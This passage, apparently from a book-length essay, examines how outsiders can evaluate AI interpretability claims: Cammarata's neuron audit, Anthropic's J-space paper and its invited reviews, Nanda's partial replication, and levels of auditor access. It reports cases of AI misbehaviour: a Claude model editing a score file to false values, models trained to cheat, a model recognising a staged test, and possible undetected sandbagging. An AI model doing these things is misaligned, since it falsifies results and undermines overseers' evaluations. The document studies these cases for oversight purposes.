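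The researchers also changed the model and the test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a third figure that avoids the difference in models. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning.

| | 2023 | 2026, same model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
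| Units | All 307,200 neurons | 500 randomly chosen neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counts as success | A short explanation predicts about half of the variation in activity | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Comparing the first two results is fairer than comparing the first and last. The difference can't be due to chance in which neurons were selected, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But the tests still differ. An explanation such as "do-it-yourself projects" may correctly describe what mainly activates a neuron but fail to predict how active the neuron is at each word. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real activations, they account for a quarter of the variation. The neuron then fails the 2023 test but may well pass the new one.

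The rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects at least two changes, better explanations and a different standard. Scoring the new explanations with the old method could separate their effects. Noticing this problem doesn't require expertise in interpretability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who isn't an interpretability researcher, calls the essay good work in his newsletter, thezvi, but warns that it doesn't show a like-for-like improvement from 1.7% to 90%.

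### When is it one job?

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

One neuron in the essay first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally also to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to new things, each related to what it responded to before. He thinks polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", and that we should treat a neuron's two or three related meanings as a group because the network treats them as similar.

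He and Nanda could agree about every passage that activates this neuron and still disagree about whether it has one job. It does if that means its inputs have a common history, but probably doesn't if it means a single description covers the inputs and excludes everything else. The 90% figure would change with the definition, and Head Topics notes that it depends on particular thresholds.

With a loose enough definition, a person can find one concept in almost any group of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic essay about Cammarata's work, illustrates his idea with an invented neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things made in Italy, including red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. But Italy makes a great many things, as do Germany and China. The explanation becomes convincing only if it also predicts new cases,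 such as the neuron responding to Italian bicycle parts but not Japanese ones.

To measure how easily people find such patterns, one could give an auditor some lists of passages from a single neuron and others that mix passages from two unrelated neurons, without revealing which are which. If the auditor also found one main function in many of the mixed lists, finding one in 90% of the single-neuron lists would be weak evidence about how networks are organized.

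Some of Cammarata's examples are more convincing because a fact outside the model supports the explanation. He describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Anyone can decode Base64 with a free tool, and a Bengali speaker can check the Bengali more easily than most interpretability researchers can.

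A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar point with a hypothetical direction in a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who has studied little thermodynamics might look at a few examples and see no simple meaning in them, while a physicist might recognize entropy at once. People who know the subject could therefore help decide whether a collection of passages belongs together, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

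On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the two have the V shape in common. This brings the two sides somewhat closer. Someone could accept the revised sentence and still call the neuron polysemantic.

### What would follow if he is right?

Nanda's other objections would apply even if everyone accepted the 90% figure. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that knowing something about what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects takes part in a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks, so the labels on both neurons would be accurate without revealing the plan.

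GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a combination may involve many more than two neurons. Most combinations presumably don't matter, but we can't identify the ones that do from labels on single neurons. Head Topics also reports the objection that researchers have to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Press accounts differ on whether Nanda raised it or Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group.

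According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both this estimate and Cammarata's 90% could be roughly right, because a person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain almost anything the model does with them. Hilton also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

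Cammarata has conceded part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he had not announced a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. In the essay, he calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. But he also argues that progress may speed up because, as in a crossword, each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. Understanding a whole network may therefore turn out to be easier than understanding one interesting part of it. He describes the strongest version of this argument, that the crossword effect might be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative.

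If the crossword argument is right, the last neurons in a network should be easier to explain than the first ones, and a map of the neurons should help researchers predict behaviour they haven't yet observed. Evidence of this kind would partly answer Nanda, whereas a rise from 90% to 95% would not.

Cammarata has promised a companion paper with technical results, including some for models with up to trillions of parameters (roughly, weights), such as Kimi K3. When MIT Technology Review wrote about the essay on 19 October, he and his colleagues expected to publish results on modern language models soon. Coverage after the 30 October revision still describes the findings as preliminary, unverified and not peer reviewed. Other specialists could therefore judge the argument and a selection of examples, but not the full audit. Qwen3-32B's weights are public, so they could examine its neurons themselves,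 but without the auditors' exact rules they might count different things.

### The split in the reception

Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from people who work in AI but not on interpretability. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who writes *Hyperdimensional*, thought the day of publication might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that "this may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". According to one observer quoted by Mowshowitz, people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability were treating the post as momentous, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, said it was fine.

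This is one person's impression of a social media feed, and the split was not complete. Cammarata is one of the best-known interpretability researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI who doesn't work on interpretability, responded with a sceptical parable. Even *Hyperdimensional* warns that Cammarata may be wrong about his finding or about what it means.

The split also doesn't prove that the researchers in the field were right. They had a good reason for restraint, because they knew that labelling a neuron is much less than explaining behaviour. But some of them had spent years on methods that would matter less if single neurons turned out to be readable, so they may have been slow to welcome the news. The other side has interests too. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and it benefits when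 people believe that interpretability works.

The rise from 2% to 90% probably explains part of the enthusiasm, because it looks like progress along a single scale with only 10% left. People who have tried to explain a model's behaviour know that there are other scales, including the one on which Hilton puts the field below 0.01%. Readers without this experience can still ask what the 90% is a percentage of, who judged which cases were successes, and what one could do if the figure were 100%. The first two questions are enough to show that the 90% and Hilton's figure don't measure the same thing.

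### Facts, definitions and importance

The specialists in these disputes disagreed about three kinds of question.

| | Group multiplication | Neurons with one job |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Does the hidden layer multiply matrices or compare cosets? | Would independent auditors who use the same rules also get about 90%? |
| Definitions | How much of a network's computation must an account cover to count as an explanation? | Do "iy" and "do it yourself" belong to one job? |
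| Importance | Do results about networks this small tell us anything about language models? | Does knowing what most neurons do make a model safer? |

The group dispute was mainly about facts. Most outsiders could not have followed it, because they would have needed to understand representations and cosets to see that the two papers contradict each other. They also could not have used the papers' reputations to decide which one to believe, since peer reviewers had accepted both. In 2024, a lay reader could reasonably conclude only that the question was open.

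Much of the argument about Cammarata's essay concerns definitions and importance, where outsiders can contribute more. Readers can decide for themselves whether they would call the "iy" example one job. A linguist used to deciding whether a word has two meanings or one meaning with two uses may judge this better than an engineer. On importance, a regulator who wants to know whether a model will deceive its users can see that a list of labelled neurons doesn't answer that question, and can ask what else is needed.

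But these questions often include a factual one. Whether 90% is an important result depends partly on how much of a model's behaviour comes from combinations that single neurons don't reveal, and Cammarata himself considers that an open question. An outsider can understand why the answer matters and notice when someone assumes it without evidence. Answering it requires experiments on the model, and the researchers who run them may disagree about the results, as they did about networks that multiply rearrangements of five cards.

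## What does a reader lose by relying on the developer's own account?

Specialists who doubt Cammarata's audit can examine Qwen3-32B themselves and repeat the count, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude contains something resembling a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe is what makes information conscious in the human brain. It published the paper with a post for general readers and commentaries by outside experts.

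Readers of this material depend on Anthropic in four ways: it picked the examples, chose the words, invited the reviewers, and is the only organisation that can look inside the model. These dependencies call for different remedies. A careful reader can recognise loaded wording without help, but still can't inspect Claude's weights.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialized processors working in parallel, mostly unconsciously. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for vectors that play a similar role in Claude, ones the model can report, bring up on request and use in many kinds of reasoning. Philosophers call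 information available in this way access-conscious. They distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it feels like to have an experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put conscious information into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used a tool called the Jacobian lens to search for vectors that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

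1. Take a text and work out how a tiny change to the residual stream, at one position in a middle layer, would shift the vectors in the final layer at that position and all later ones. Mathematicians call the table of these effects a Jacobian.
2. Do this for a thousand texts and average the tables.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by the averaged table. Then use the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
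4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, for an activation h in a given layer:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(vector in this layer at position t)

scores = W_U × norm(J × h)

The average covers all the texts and every pair of positions where t′ is at or after t. W_U is the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, and "norm" is a rescaling the model also applies in normal use.

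The averaging matters because the effects of a small change can depend on the text. Suppose that, in three texts, a change raises the later score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 times the size of the change, and shifts the score for "Tuesday" by 6, −3 and −3 times. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 0 for "Tuesday", so the lens reads this change as "spider". The large effect on "Tuesday" came from the subject of one text.

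An older method, the logit lens, skips the first two steps and applies the output step directly to the activation. It works in late layers but mostly gives noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it goes straight to the answer. On a question about the colour of Mars, it showed "red" from early on, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

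The lens assigns every token its own vector in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The units that carry the J-space also carry everything else the model represents, so it isn't a separate compartment, as its name might suggest. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. The lens only has labels for concepts that are a single token, so the idea of a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate the model) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together.

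### What the swaps changed

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model completed it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers.

They then swapped "spider" for "ant". To do this, they wrote the activation as an amount of the "spider" vector, an amount of the "ant" vector and a remainder, then exchanged the two amounts and left the remainder unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant" would end up with half a unit of "spider" and 3 units of "ant". After the swap, Claude's answer changed to "6".

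| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer followed the swap in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% each for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Swapping the answer itself took effect only in later layers |
| Find the middle step by another method, then swap only the part of it in the J-space | The answer followed in 61% of 90 trials | 28% for the part outside the J-space |
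| Swap one country, month, animal or number for another | The answer followed in 76 of 192 trials | 101 of 192 when the swap was twice as strong |
| Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads Spanish | It named the wrong language almost every time | It went on writing in Spanish |
| Remove the ten most active vectors at each position | Two-step reasoning fell to near zero at the strongest setting | Multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment were almost unaffected |

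Some results of this kind were to be expected, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The lens selects vectors by their effect on the model's output, so changing those vectors should change what the model reports. The leg-count result is more informative because "spider" isn't itself the answer.

However, the "spider" vector might contain a little of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should start to work in the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". But across the 50 questions, swapping the middle step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

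The results on Spanish passages make it less likely that the swap works just by forcing a new word on the model. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, but replacing it with "French" affected only some of them. The model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still detected a French sentence when asked whether the passage contained one. The test used only eight passages, however.

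A reader who knows basic statistics can follow all of this. For instance, a 70% success rate on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. But the reader can't check whether the numbers in the paper match what the model produced.

### The examples a reader gets to see

Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a swap of "spider" for "ant" that makes Claude answer "6" instead of "8". It leaves out the success rates, so readers don't learn that the same kind of swap fails in three of ten cases for Sonnet 4.5 and in almost half for Haiku 4.5.

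The post's other main example is a swap of "France" for "China", after which Claude gives Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In the paper, the corresponding experiment succeeded in about 40% of trials, with countries doing best and number words worst. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them there in a way that the vectors for single tokens don't capture. Someone who read only the post wouldn't learn that such swaps often fail, or that they work better for some kinds of words than others.

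Picking a clear example is reasonable in a short post, and anyone who opens the paper can find the totals. But some of the paper's most striking examples have no total. During a safety audit, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Readers can't interpret this seemingly damning result without knowing how often the lens shows "manipulation" when a model edits such a file for an honest reason.

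The paper does include such a comparison for models deliberately trained to misbehave. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary programming tasks to a model that had learned to cheat on them, and to a version without that training. At one position at the start of the reply, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared often in the first model and hardly ever in the second. This is much better evidence that the words are connected with the training, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms the lens would raise in normal use.

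Gurnee and colleagues also write that, at some positions and layers, they can't make sense of the words at the top of the list. They haven't measured systematically how often this happens. In the post, Anthropic describes the output as a list of words "which we can simply read". A reader who has seen only successful readings can't tell how selectively they were chosen.

### From vectors to thoughts

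The headings in the two documents show how the wording changes between paper and post.

| Gurnee and colleagues' paper | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|
| "The J-space supports verbal report" | "Claude reports what's in its J-space" |
| "The J-space is subject to directed modulation" | "Claude can control its J-space on request" |
| "The J-space mediates internal reasoning" | "Claude thinks in its J-space" |
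| "Using the J-lens for alignment auditing" | "Monitoring Claude's thoughts for misbehavior" |

The post's headings mostly have Claude as their subject and describe it as reporting, controlling and thinking, while the subject of the paper's headings is a set of vectors or a tool. The post also introduces the phrase "on its mind" for a word whose vector is active, and says that vectors "light up", a phrase that popular accounts of brain scans use for brain regions.

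The technical paper isn't neutral either. Before the company's post referred to "thoughts", Gurnee and colleagues had written in it of a window into a model's "thought processes" and of shaping what a model thinks.

A reader can correct much of this alone by replacing the developer's description with what was measured. "Spider was on Claude's mind" becomes "the activation contained a large amount of the vector that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce 'spider'". The leg-count result still holds when described this way, because the researchers changed the vector and the answer changed. Other statements become weaker. According to the post, a Claude deprived of its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active vectors at each position over a range of layers. The model became bad at two-step questions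 and rhyming poems, but it still did much better at school mathematics when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

A developer's post may also omit qualifications that appear in the paper. In one experiment, researchers told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in a version of the model from before it was trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic's post says that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails", but Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, brings up the word. Their experiment could hardly have shown this, since the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving almost no trials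 where the model succeeded for comparison.

Anthropic's post does keep the most important caveat, that the experiments don't show that Claude has feelings or experiences as humans do. Anthropic also says that the lens is imperfect and can name only single tokens, and that the brain's workspace relies on loops that Claude lacks within a single pass through its layers.

Unicog's *A global workspace in language models*, a notice on the website that hosts one of the invited commentaries, reports a "strikingly similar divide" between accessible and inaccessible processing in the brain and in Claude. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) is more cautious, describing the researchers as "arguing" that models have something "functionally like" the brain's workspace. It also mentions that the lens averages over many contexts, a detail Anthropic's post leaves out.

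Forrest and Caravello, two lawyers at Paul, Weiss, discussed the research on the firm's podcast in an episode called *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* The episode's summary refers to a "newly discovered" workspace. Whether consciousness requires a workspace is disputed, and Gurnee and colleagues write that such functions may be neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. Only the question mark in the title reflects this uncertainty. The episode lists Anthropic's paper and an IBM article as sources, but none of the invited commentaries. By contrast, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for a technical audience, says the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and it reproduces a small example on an open model.

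These few accounts aren't a fair sample of the coverage, but they show that a claim doesn't necessarily become less accurate with every retelling. They also show that experts can make small errors. Four of the invited reviewers reverse the spider experiment, saying that "spider" replaced "ant" and the answer changed from "6" to "8". Their argument doesn't depend on the direction, but someone who read only their account would misunderstand the experiment.

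### Reviewers by invitation

Anthropic published the commentaries together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Each of the three groups of reviewers had knowledge that most readers lack.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the developer's paper, so they could judge whether its results match what the theory predicts for brains. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports many parallels and several gaps. In the brain, for example, a stimulus that is just strong enough to be noticed enters the workspace either fully or not at all, which neuroscientists call ignition. The first draft of the developer's paper contained no evidence of ignition.

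That draft changed while they were reviewing it. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project, in May and June 2026, and they mark the later findings in italics. One of these came from a test of ignition, in which Anthropic's researchers blended the starting vectors of two countries in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The activation changed gradually with the blend in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network onward, it jumped from one country to the other.

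Dehaene and Naccache also thought that the J-space held too much. About 25 vectors are active at a time, whereas human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis showed that many of these vectors belong together. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point, and one or two in any layer.

This exchange improved the paper, and the italics let readers see where. But the reviewers proposed experiments and then read the results, while Anthropic ran them. They had to take from the company that the lens works as described, that the code was correct and that the printed examples are typical. They also have a stake in the answer. If a workspace emerges in a language model without anyone designing it, their theory looks more important, and they write that they are delighted. (Dehaene also acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8 helped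 him with the first draft of the commentary, which some readers may want to know.)

Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote the second commentary with Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, another research organisation. Butlin and colleagues could judge what follows from the results if they are correct. They separate three claims:

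1. Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialized modules to which it broadcasts.

They consider the evidence for the first claim strong. They see encouraging signs for the second but aren't convinced. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between the two groups. The lens would still find both. It selects vectors that influence the output, so it wouldn't be surprising if these vectors also had influence elsewhere in the network.

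Gurnee and colleagues have a partial answer. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copy J-space vectors most strongly and faithfully. When researchers injected a concept into the model's activations, the model could name it 54% of the time. Switching these heads off reduced that rate to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. Butlin and colleagues count such heads as evidence of a shared mechanism but point out that the scores used to pick them are averages, so the heads might carry only some parts of the J-space.

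On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace", but a reader who knows it from neuroscience will expect more than the experiments have established.

Butlin and colleagues consider the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research so far, though they are still very uncertain whether any such model has experiences. Both judgements depend on Anthropic's measurements, which they discuss in detail but did not repeat.

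The invited commentaries all include criticism, but the choice of reviewers determined which criticism readers would see. The paper's acknowledgments list more than a dozen other people who commented on earlier versions, including Michael Graziano, whose attention schema theory offers a different account of consciousness. Their comments aren't in the published collection, so readers can't tell whether a scientist with a rival theory raised an objection and, if so, whether Anthropic answered it.

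### A partial replication on Qwen

The third reviewer was Nanda, who used to write papers with Anthropic's researchers and now works for a competitor. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) divides the paper into four claims. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in some kind of "cognitive space", and that the Jacobian lens finds this space better than the logit lens does. He is somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses that researchers must then test in other ways. He declines to give a strong opinion on whether the space is analogous to a global workspace because he doesn't feel qualified.

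Unlike the other reviewers, Nanda tried the method himself. Anthropic had sent him an advance draft, and he worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to build a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged over 25 texts instead of a thousand, though Anthropic's tests suggest that 25 is enough. Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims. The individual results are more mixed.

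| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports having thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Moderate success |
| Finding distinct groups of layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Questions in several languages | Replicated |
| Prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to an overly strict test |
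| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step questions are the same type as the one about the spider. Nanda's example of what might go wrong is the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model may have a general direction for French things, which champagne activates, and a separate one for capitals. It could then get Paris in a single step by adding the two, without first working out that the country is France. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, even though "France" was never a middle step. The timing of the swaps counts against this in Claude. Nanda thinks something like it did happen in Qwen, because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy.

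So the replication does not settle the paper's best-known result. Readers who saw only the sentence "We have replicated the core claims" would probably assume that it does. Anthropic itself describes the replication more accurately, as covering "some of our findings".

Nanda lists poetry and arithmetic among the results from Claude that he found hardest to explain without a cognitive space. In the arithmetic example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of the list at successive depths. Nanda's own arithmetic tests failed, so his confidence on this point comes from Anthropic's data. He suggests that his team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable. For poetry, another possible explanation is that the models differ, as Gemma and Qwen did in Ma and Rui's rhyme tests.

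Working with an open model also let Nanda's team make a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". The lens showed such tokens on ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognizes the pun. When the researchers suppressed the vectors for these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda says his team picked this example by hand and that the finding is preliminary. But anyone with suitable hardware can try other sentences.

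### What only Anthropic can check

Anthropic released code for the lens and the prompts from the main experiments, and the website Neuronpedia lets people try the lens on open models without programming. Readers therefore depend less on Anthropic's examples, because outsiders can review the method without an invitation and run the same prompts, or new ones, on open models. But a result from an open model such as Qwen is direct evidence only about that model. A matching result makes the claim about Claude more plausible, but if the results differ, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a mistake, the outsider did, or the two models work differently.

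Some comparisons in the paper have no public substitute. To argue that training Claude as an assistant gave the J-space a point of view, Gurnee and colleagues compared the finished model with the version from before that training. In one prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. The lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the finished model, and "pain" and "now" for the earlier version. The public can talk to the finished model, but Anthropic doesn't offer the earlier version. There is also no public substitute for the models trained to cheat, or for the observation that Claude privately labelled a staged ethics test as fake.

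Readers could be unable to see an error in such a comparison from the published paper, as with the software bug behind the 2021 diagram of induction heads. Gurnee and colleagues may have made no such error, but the reviewers can't rule one out because they had the same description of Claude's activations as every other reader.

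## What can outsiders test when a model's weights are closed?

Anthropic's reviewers could propose experiments on Claude, but only Anthropic could run them. How much outsiders can check for themselves depends on what a developer lets them see and change. There are many levels of access between reading a paper and having a copy of the weights.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) name the main levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs, which anyone can do through a chat window or an API (a connection that lets a program send prompts to the model). Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as a few activations or the probability of each possible next token. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights, all the activations and the ability to train it further.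 "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

The next table adds published text as the lowest level and shows what an outsider can do at each level to test the four layers of a claim.

| Access | Measurement | Causal claim | Interpretation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | See whether the numbers agree with each other | See whether there was an intervention and a control | Compare the wording with the result | See how many cases there were and who picked them |
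| Chat or API | Nothing | Nothing directly | Test what the explanation predicts about behaviour | Try the behaviour on new inputs |
| Selected activations | Check the ones supplied | Nothing | Check labels against passages | Look for the same activation on new inputs, if the outsider may choose them |
| Weights | Repeat it | Repeat it and try other interventions | Test rival explanations | Test any input, but only on this model |
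| Training data and records | Little | Little | See whether the model could have memorized the answer | See how many experiments came before the published one |

Outsiders need something close to white-box access to test the causal claim, because they can't change an activation through a chat window. If the claim is about features, then besides the weights they need the second network that defines those features, or the money to train another. If they use the developer's network, any mistakes in it carry over into their test.

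A model's behaviour can still count against an explanation of how it works. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku defaults to saying it can't answer a question, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. In one case, the model made up a paper by a researcher, apparently because the familiar name switched the default off even though the model couldn't recall the person's papers.

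Anyone who can chat with the model can test the general version of this explanation. They could ask it for a paper by each of 50 researchers whose names are familiar but whose papers are not, then by each of 50 people who don't exist, and count the invented titles. If the general version holds, the real names should produce more invented titles. If both groups produce equally many, it probably doesn't hold. Finding more for the real names would be weaker evidence, because the model might behave this way for another reason, such as having seen many training examples of people admitting they had never heard of someone. The test works only while the developer still offers that model.

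### The argument over API access

By January 2024, some developers had let outside auditors examine their most advanced models, but as far as the public knew, these auditors had little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Testing can therefore prove that a failure exists but does little to rule one out. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match what led to them.

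One of their examples concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservative and liberal users differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for differences. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can train a probe on them to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence than similar answers alone that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

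The reasoning is sound, but a probe will probably rarely fail to detect the information. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues found with BERT that a probe can pick up the words of a text even in a network with random weights. If a user writes "as a conservative", a probe will probably detect it in any model, sycophantic or not. A probe that fails may also be too simple for the way the model stores the information.

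*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every informative audit needs. It argues that black-box tests reflect how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Outputs may be most of what matters to a regulator who wants to know whether a model gives out dangerous instructions, but not to someone checking a claim about what happens inside the model, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

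Two years later, Uuk (2026) reported in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that outside evaluators still usually had only API access, with no access to activations or weights. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He cites the evaluation organisation METR, which warned that its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing.

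### Keeping the weights secret

Developers reasonably worry that deeper access would leak their models, and this applies to activations as well as weights. Suppose part of a network multiplies a vector of two numbers by a matrix. If an auditor sees (1, 0) go in and (3, 5) come out, the first column of the matrix must be 3 and 5. If (0, 1) then gives (2, 7), the auditor has the whole matrix. The vectors in Gemma-3-27B have 5,376 numbers, so 5,376 sufficiently different inputs would reveal a matrix that acts on them, provided the auditor sees the exact inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues therefore point out that withholding the weights isn't enough to protect them, while sharing a small subset would probably do no harm.

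Casper and colleagues mainly propose letting auditors run their own code on the developer's servers. With this "de facto white-box access", auditors can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. They could write their programs using a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some requests would reveal too much, so somebody would have to settle disputes between auditors and developers. Alternatively, auditors could work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

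In 2024, designing an interface that was both flexible and secure was still an open research problem. The problem is harder for interpretability, because researchers tend to choose each experiment based on the last result, and they will try fewer experiments if they have to submit every program for approval.

### The graphs Anthropic published

In March 2025, Anthropic let outsiders see selected activations from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues published a paper on the model with interactive diagrams, called attribution graphs, of what it computed on particular prompts. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

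As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers make such a graph in six steps:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream in one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training favours accurate imitation and few active features.
2. Put the imitation in place of the MLPs and leave the attention heads as they are. The result is the replacement model.
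3. For one prompt, fix the attention shares at their values in the original model and add error nodes, which supply whatever the imitation got wrong.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
6. Sort the remaining features into groups by hand, name the groups, and draw them as boxes with arrows.

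Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model from step 2 on a small 18-layer research model. The best version produced the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or that were very easy to predict, so the figure would be different for ordinary text.

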